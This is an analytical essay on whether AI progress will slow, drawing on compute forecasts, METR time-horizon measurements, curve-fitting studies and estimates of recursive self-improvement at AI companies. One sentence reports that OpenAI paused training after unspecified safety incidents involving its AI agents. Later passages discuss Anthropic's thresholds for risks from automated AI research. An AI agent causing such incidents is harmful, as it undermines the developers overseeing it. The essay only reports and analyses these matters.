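Total computing power would still grow by 70% in 2029, which is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" when spending stops growing. But leading companies that can no longer increase their share of the total would see their computing power grow 1.7-fold a year instead of four- or fivefold.

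Better methods would make up for part of the difference. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same quality with less computation, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others (2024) that the computation required falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 6.3.

Multiplying the growth in computation by the efficiency gain gives the growth in "effective" computation, which is now about 5 × 2.5, or 12.6-fold a year using unrounded figures. The last two columns of the table show how fast capability would grow compared with today if every tenfold increase in effective computation added the same amount of capability.

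| Efficiency gain per year | Effective computation now, growth per year | Speed if computation grows 1.7-fold (%) | Speed if computation stays constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 41 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | 12.6-fold | 57 | 36 |
| 6.3-fold | 32-fold | 69 | 53 |

With the central estimate, if growth in computing power slowed to 1.7-fold a year, progress would slow by a little under half. A tenfold increase in effective computation would take 19 months instead of 11. If computing power stopped growing, progress could continue at anywhere from an eighth to half of its present speed, so our uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency matters as much as that about chips.

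The calculation probably understates the slowdown in one respect. Researchers test new methods by running experiments on the same scarce chips, so slower growth in computing power might also slow improvements in efficiency. On the other hand, AI might take over some of that research.

Gains in running costs are faster and even more varied. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures also include the effects of cheaper chips and smaller models, so they can't simply replace the training estimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

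### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026). He thinks companies are running out of cheap ways to use more computation. He wrote that the growth of pre-training had stalled and that reinforcement learning had become the main source of progress.

Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it began as a small part of training costs. Suppose pre-training costs 100 and reinforcement learning costs 10. Raising the latter to 100 brings the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 1,100, five and a half times as much. Ord estimated that companies had about one cheap tenfold increase left and could afford one more after it. At fivefold growth a year, the first would last about 17 months, until mid-2027, and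 the second until the end of 2028.

Ord also doubts that reinforcement learning is worth its cost. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to think for longer. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. METR's chart shows AI doing ever longer tasks, and in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the cost of those tasks is rising in a similar way. If it is, AI may become able to do a week's work but cost more than a person would.

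The strongest reply comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which compared the cost of running models on METR's tasks with the cost of paying a human to do them. Longer tasks take more computation, but they also take a person more time, so AI can cost more per task without becoming more expensive relative to a human. Redwood Research found that this ratio has not risen across successive leading models, measured at the length of task each completes half the time. Even when it capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, that length doubled about every three months. On this evidence, heavier spending per task didn't cause the trend, and companies could still spend more per task to have AI complete longer ones.

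Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a task that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. It also argues that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are too limited to support Ord's conclusion, and that the method has probably become more efficient since the first reasoning models.

Redwood Research has the stronger argument about costs, because it compared them directly. But past costs cannot show how much further training can grow, and Ord's forecast for 2027 depends mostly on that. His argument also fits the limits on chips and money, which suggest that computing will grow more slowly from about the same time. He adds that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a program can check, which are also the ones that benchmarks tend to measure. Progress in other skills could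 therefore slow before benchmark results show it.

If growth in training slows, scarcity may not be the cause. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after safety incidents involving its AI agents, although it had the chips and money to continue.

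## What measurements of AI capability show about the shape of its growth

If growth in training slows for any reason, AI's abilities should also improve more slowly. To detect the slowdown, researchers need a measure that can rise for as long as ability does, and most AI tests don't provide one.

### Why test scores flatten

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a maximum score of 100%, so a plateau near the top shows only that the test has become too easy. Models now reach the top of new tests very quickly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers then write harder tests, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so no long-term trend line connects them. A top score also doesn't prove that a model has mastered the skill. By 2018, language models scored higher than humans on a reading comprehension test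 but were still useless for most tasks.

Small gains in accuracy near 100% can also matter a lot. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. The improvement barely shows on a chart of accuracy per step, but the model can now do tasks ten times as long. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others (2025) showing that ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length.

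### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates tasks of very different difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of this measurement that METR introduced in January 2026, which uses 228 tasks related to software engineering.

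METR recruits software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model took.

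METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and t is how long the task takes a human. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 and the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by about two thirds, so its chance of success is about 60% on a task half as long as its 50% horizon and about 40% on one twice as long.

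METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. In the first version, from March 2025, the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

The doubling time depends on the years included. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 version, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. The trend line back to 2019 also combines results from two sets of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new tasks, partly because some were no longer available and the oldest needed different software. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

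*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures for the first four models in the next table. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, counted here as 40 hours.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since previous row (months) |
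|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 |

If the horizon were levelling off, its doubling time would be getting longer. The increase from three to four months in the last row is only weak evidence of levelling off, because METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

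### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

In a February 2026 preprint, Ge and colleagues used METR's earlier data to fit a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had classed each of these models as state of the art when it was released. The fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a fit of this kind put it far in the future.

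They also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ b (1 + γ₂ r)

Here h is the horizon, b the ability of the basic language model and r the contribution of training it to reason. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. The fitted inflection point for b was 21 November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for r was 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning kept the horizon growing as basic models levelled off, and another breakthrough would have to do the same when reasoning levels off.

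The next table shows how far each curve was from METR's horizons. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials and with flexible curves called splines in place of the S-curves.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) | What the fit tried to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 | Horizons |
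| Two parts, S-curves | 204 | 14 | Success on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Two parts, splines | 512 | 23 | Success on tasks |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Success on tasks |

The single S-curve has a much lower error than the other curves, but it is the only one that was fitted to minimise the error in this table. It also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two.

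Measuring errors in minutes gives the latest models nearly all the influence on the fitted curve. Suppose a curve is 50% too high for GPT-4, whose horizon was 4 minutes. The error is 2 minutes, or 4 when squared. If the curve is 10% too high for GPT-5, whose horizon was 3 hours, the error is 18 minutes, or 324 when squared, so the smaller percentage error counts 81 times as much. If errors are measured in logarithms instead, the GPT-4 error counts 18 times as much as the GPT-5 error. Murphy's two ways of fitting US energy use differed for the same reason.

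Data from before 2024 can therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted to values in minutes. Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max) came out after the supposed inflection point. The claim that growth had begun to slow depended largely on them.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had too few models to set any aside for testing, so they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to, and they accept that comparing errors between such different fits isn't fair. They also note that they modelled only two of the many things that improve AI. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their curves as an alternative, not a forecast. The later conference version, *Position*, has a bolder title but the same aim.

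### What the next models ruled out

The paper doesn't give the S-curve's ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The curve must then have been below GPT-5's horizon of about three hours, which came two months later. The ceiling was therefore no higher than about six hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the preprint, has a horizon of about 12 hours. The margin of error extends down to 5 hours, so this result alone doesn't quite rule out a six-hour ceiling. But METR later put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which does rule it out.

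The two-part model allowed more growth. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours would give about nine hours. Since r can at most double after its inflection point, and b had less than a doubling left, the horizon would level off below 36 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is 40 hours, it has passed this ceiling too, though the calculation is rough and METR has changed its tasks since.

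METR's seven-month doubling trend was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, it gives 11 hours for September 2026, about a quarter of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The trend was fitted to all the years since 2019, so it averaged the faster growth since 2024 with the slower growth before it.

These results rule out a ceiling of a few hours but not a much higher one. Suppose the true ceiling is 400 hours, or ten working weeks. At 40 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, a logistic curve would still have nine tenths of its original percentage growth rate. A doubling time that started at 3.6 months would have lengthened to 4.0. METR's measurements are far too noisy to show that difference, even though the horizon could grow at most another tenfold.

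### Four shapes that fit equally well

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's data using the same statistical model. The model comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. METR's own curves don't separately model differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

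The four shapes describe how ability changes over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic and power-law curves can bend upwards, which makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, and the fourth curve levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well. The table shows when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work. Moss connects the 125-year threshold with forecasts of fully automated coding.

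| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages over many plausible versions of each curve. For the straight line, the 95% range for the date of reaching one month runs from March 2028 to May 2029. Moss warns that these ranges are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

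Moss's straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (range 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's. He also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, like von Foerster's for population. The data hardly changed the date he had assumed, so they contain almost no information about it.

A METR researcher suggested in reply that adding older models could help separate the curves. Moss tried it, and the four still fitted about equally well. The longer record bends visibly around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, so no single smooth curve describes it well. Forecasters have to either explain the bend or leave out the early years and rely on only about two years of data.

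Moss's comparison ended with models from late 2025, so it doesn't include the rise to 12 hours and beyond. That rise makes an early ceiling less likely, though a distant one is still possible.

### Whether human time is a steady scale

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption in METR's method, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 models.

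The assumption worked well for most task lengths, but tasks of between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method was better than METR's at predicting success on tasks not used to fit it, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

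METR's exponential trend remains after correcting for the uneven scale. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability, suitably rescaled, instead of time, the result almost matched METR's chart (R² = 0.996). METR had fitted one straight relationship across all task lengths, so the flat stretch had little effect on how it ranked and spaced the models. Nguyen and Fithian state that they don't challenge the exponential growth.

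They are more concerned about what happens when METR adds longer tasks. Tasks that take people a week may not be harder for AI than those that take a day, for instance if they just contain more of the same routine work. The measured horizon would then jump even if the models had improved only a little. If difficulty instead rose steeply at some length, the horizon would stall while ability kept growing, and the chart would look like the top of an S-curve. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the tasks' difficulty with their length, as Nguyen and Fithian did for shorter tasks.

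### Running out of difficult tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but the length of METR's tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure reliably. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the upper limit of its estimated time horizon was as high as 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

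Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports its time horizon as roughly 16 hours and includes METR's warning that the measurement is noisy. It was the last model on that version of the chart, in May 2026. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every release. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR may measure a model some time after its release or skip it, so a gap in the chart doesn't indicate a slowdown.

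METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

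This matches the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted, for much the same reason as Ord, that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November results show no slowdown yet, but the prediction also covers 2027, which has not begun.

Human completion times are also harder to measure for long tasks. In a discussion of Moss's analysis, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks in the earlier set had times from people who had completed them. The rest had estimates. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a real time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the real time. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a factor of three equals nearly six months of progress.

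### Has progress sped up?

Like METR's chart, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is evidence of faster growth since 2024. It combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. The index avoids saturation because harder tests can replace easy ones without changing the scale.

An ECI point has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. But in the kind of statistical model used for such an index, each additional point multiplies an AI's odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. A straight line on the ECI is therefore comparable to a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

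Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on a programming test called WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, compared their forecasts with later data, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Ge and colleagues had too few AI models to test their own curves this way.

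Three of the four measures showed progress accelerating. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves forecast progress nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't tell whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up.

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fit the data best. This test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup companies haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

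None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so the test could not have estimated where growth would end. The test could still have shown a slowdown, because some of the curves allow a second line that is less steep than the first.

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 times.

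Part of this evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. An estimate that left out some of the newest models was lower, at 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change of speed before or after, though the public models alone could be read that way. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump makes every later date earlier by the same amount, while faster growth shifts distant dates more than near ones.

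METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it.

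The result also covers only one company. Anthropic can improve faster than it did before while the best model from any company improves at a steady rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far above the existing ECI trend, although its position on METR's chart had caused a sensation.

### Reliability

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects more fundamentally that METR's chart uses a low bar, 50% success, and doesn't measure whether a model is reliable. He adds that models have plenty of room to improve at completing METR's tasks 80% or 95% of the time, so Mythos had not exhausted the test at those success rates.

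The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Extending METR's formula from the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success, compared with nearly five hours at 50%. Nobody has measured the 95% horizon directly, and some of the failures come from flaws in the test. If a task is listed as taking a human 20 minutes but really takes 5 hours, a model that fails it looks unreliable on short tasks. Such errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve and shorten the estimated horizon at high success rates.

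Experts disagree about even the 80% horizon. METR reported 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Moss estimates 0.8 minutes when he allows for the full range of difficulty among tasks of the same length. The statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model, and his estimates for leading AI models were about twice METR's. He suspects that Moss counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

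When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, it often solves some of them every time and fails others every time. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If each attempt had been independent, with the chance of success that METR's curve gives for a task of that length, all attempts would have ended the same way in about 60% of cases. They did in 83%. People who use a model may therefore be able to learn which tasks it solves reliably.

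### Horizons in real work

METR also acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Nathan Witkin quotes its list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Nguyen and Fithian mention studies in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success, both in understanding videos and across a wide range of economically useful tasks.

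In 2026, AI companies began to publish how often their agents complete real research tasks. Naam compared these data with METR horizons that he estimated from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He estimates that the best METR horizon at 80% success had reached 26.7 hours by September, which is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

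Naam's 26.7 hours looks too high. If METR's estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is its usual 50% horizon, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be just under four hours. OpenAI's figure would then still be only about a twentieth of METR's.

A constant gap would not change the shape of growth, since a twentieth of an exponential is also exponential. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

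OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of tasks that differ in length. The last two rows of the next table apply METR's formula to these rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
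| Estimated horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimates at 80% success are rough, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, and they support his claim of slow growth at this level. At 50% success, the horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's horizon. The table shows rapid progress even without the formula, since in October agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

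One possible reason is that some tasks fail no matter how capable the agent is, because the request is unclear or what the researcher wants can't be done. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. If 15% of tasks were like this, agents would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% success overall, so the 80% horizon could stay short for a long time while the 50% horizon kept growing. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would keep success rates down.

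An overall success rate can also change because researchers assign different work, even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

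METR's November results include some from tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The results don't yet show how fast AI's judgement is improving, because METR would have to repeat the tests on later models to find a trend.

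## Whether AI research done by AI could delay a levelling-off

AI agents already do some of the research that improves AI. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress might keep its pace even after companies can no longer increase their spending on chips. People call this recursive self-improvement, though some reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without human help. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

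### The feedback equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when an equally good model takes half the computation to train. The feedback is then

dA/dt = cA^p

where p is the strength of the feedback and c covers everything outside it, such as the number of human researchers and chips. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(p−1). This falls as A rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1.

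After a tenfold gain, the growth rate is 10^(p−1) times its starting value. In the table, each case starts at threefold growth a year, and c stays constant.

| p | Growth rate after a tenfold gain (% of start) | First tenfold gain (years) | Second (years) | Third (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 158 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The last row is the hyperbolic equation that von Foerster used for population, so A would reach infinity after about 4.6 years. In the first row, progress slows a great deal but has no ceiling.

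Growth can also speed up when p is below 1, because c can grow. Suppose p is 0.8 and a company hires enough people and buys enough chips to double c while A rises tenfold. The rise in A alone would reduce the growth rate to 63% of its starting value, but doubling c brings it to 126%, the same as p = 1.1 would produce with c constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

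### What makes the feedback stronger or weaker

The equation for research productivity was dA/dt = cRA^φ, where R is research effort and φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If AI does the research, R depends on A. When R grows in proportion to A^m, the two exponents add up:

p = φ + m

p is higher if a small improvement in AI adds a lot of research labour, which raises m. This could happen when models become good enough to finish whole tasks that researchers previously had to do themselves. Better models also earn more money, which buys more chips and creates a second feedback loop.

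φ falls as new ideas become harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took ever more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, the boost from past progress has been far too weak to sustain exponential growth on its own.

Scarce chips lower m. If a company doubles its AI researchers but not its chips, each researcher has to wait longer to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training.

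Any steps that still need a person also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the person did the remaining 20% at the old speed, research would be five times as fast. Further improvements in AI could not raise that figure until AI took over some of the remaining steps.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of training than others. If two processes each use half of the computation and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55%, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A second tenfold gain in the same process reduces the total to 50.5%, which raises overall efficiency by only another 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect such spurts because AI helps most where a program can easily check the result. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already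 uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

A ceiling K on A itself can end even accelerating growth. Adding the brake from the logistic equation gives

dA/dt = cA^p(1 − A/K)

With p = 1.2, percentage growth rises until A reaches a sixth of the ceiling, then falls. Stronger feedback makes this peak come sooner. Without the brake, the case in the table's last row reaches 1,000 times the starting level in 3.4 years, compared with 6.3 years for exponential growth. AI research done by AI can therefore delay a levelling-off caused by a shortage of researchers or chips, but if the limit is physical, it makes AI reach that limit sooner.

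Steam pumps in coal mines had a similar role. They helped British coal output grow for two centuries, but they did not stop costs from rising or customers from switching to oil.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate, using the ECI to measure capability. Training must become about 15% more efficient to gain one ECI point. They assume that training efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each 1% increase in effort has come with a 1% increase in efficiency. For growth to continue at a constant rate without outside help, each ECI point must therefore make AI research about 15% more productive. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies released coding agents.

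By this estimate, the feedback has about 60% of the strength needed to keep percentage growth from slowing. If past progress neither helps nor hinders new progress (φ = 0), p is about 0.6. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then cut percentage growth to about 40% of its starting rate, unless outside inputs grew.

The result depends heavily on how fast training methods have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With the other figures unchanged, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Another estimate, for the initial training of the largest models, is 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to 18%.

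Research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than the assumed threefold a year, each unit of effort has produced less progress than that rate implies, and the threshold is higher.

Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that each ECI point now adds more to research than it used to, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. But such an acceleration might make AI much better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, without improving it as quickly at the wider range of work the economy depends on.

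Naam, who compared METR's horizons with real research tasks, is much more sceptical. He calculated the same month that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it at 10% to 20% of the required strength on the scale above, rather than 60%. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would prevent runaway improvement unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

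Part of his case is that AI still can't do research alone. OpenAI's models completed 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help. If failures were independent, the models would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time, and a research project contains far more than ten. In Anthropic's data, AI led or collaborated on over 90% of the company's research tasks but finished none autonomously.

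These data are good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about the feedback from AI into AI research, because a tool that helps people work faster also strengthens that feedback. Autonomy becomes more important later, when only the human steps are left to speed up.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic and METR have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of that research. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, Zvi reports.

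On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. METR attributes most of it to AI (its best guess is about 80%) and thinks AI's contribution has grown over time.

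METR had good reason to check for other causes, because reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to the earlier acceleration, would have sped up progress whether or not AI helped develop them. These models first appeared during METR's comparison period, so METR's slower baseline rate already includes some of their effect.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they got about 12 times as much done as they would have without AI. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

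By Cunningham and colleagues' test, growth is self-sustaining if research productivity doubles with a gain of fewer than five ECI points. At the industry's recent pace of 14 points a year, five points take just over four months, so the doubling at Anthropic would put the feedback close to the threshold. This conclusion depends on the polls being reliable. METR (2026) had dismissed an earlier Anthropic survey in May as weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

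Making staff faster also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, since experiments still take time and chips. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the figure at about eight times. If the relationship is a power law, these estimates imply that making staff 12 times as productive would make progress 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI has contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

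The staff may have exaggerated, but the two figures also cover different periods. METR's estimate is an average over the past year, while the 12-fold figure applies only to the newest model. Todd still thought in May 2026 that researchers' higher productivity was probably not enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment. METR's range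 of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side of 2, so the measurement alone can't show whether the threshold has been met, but the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, which supports Cotra's view.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

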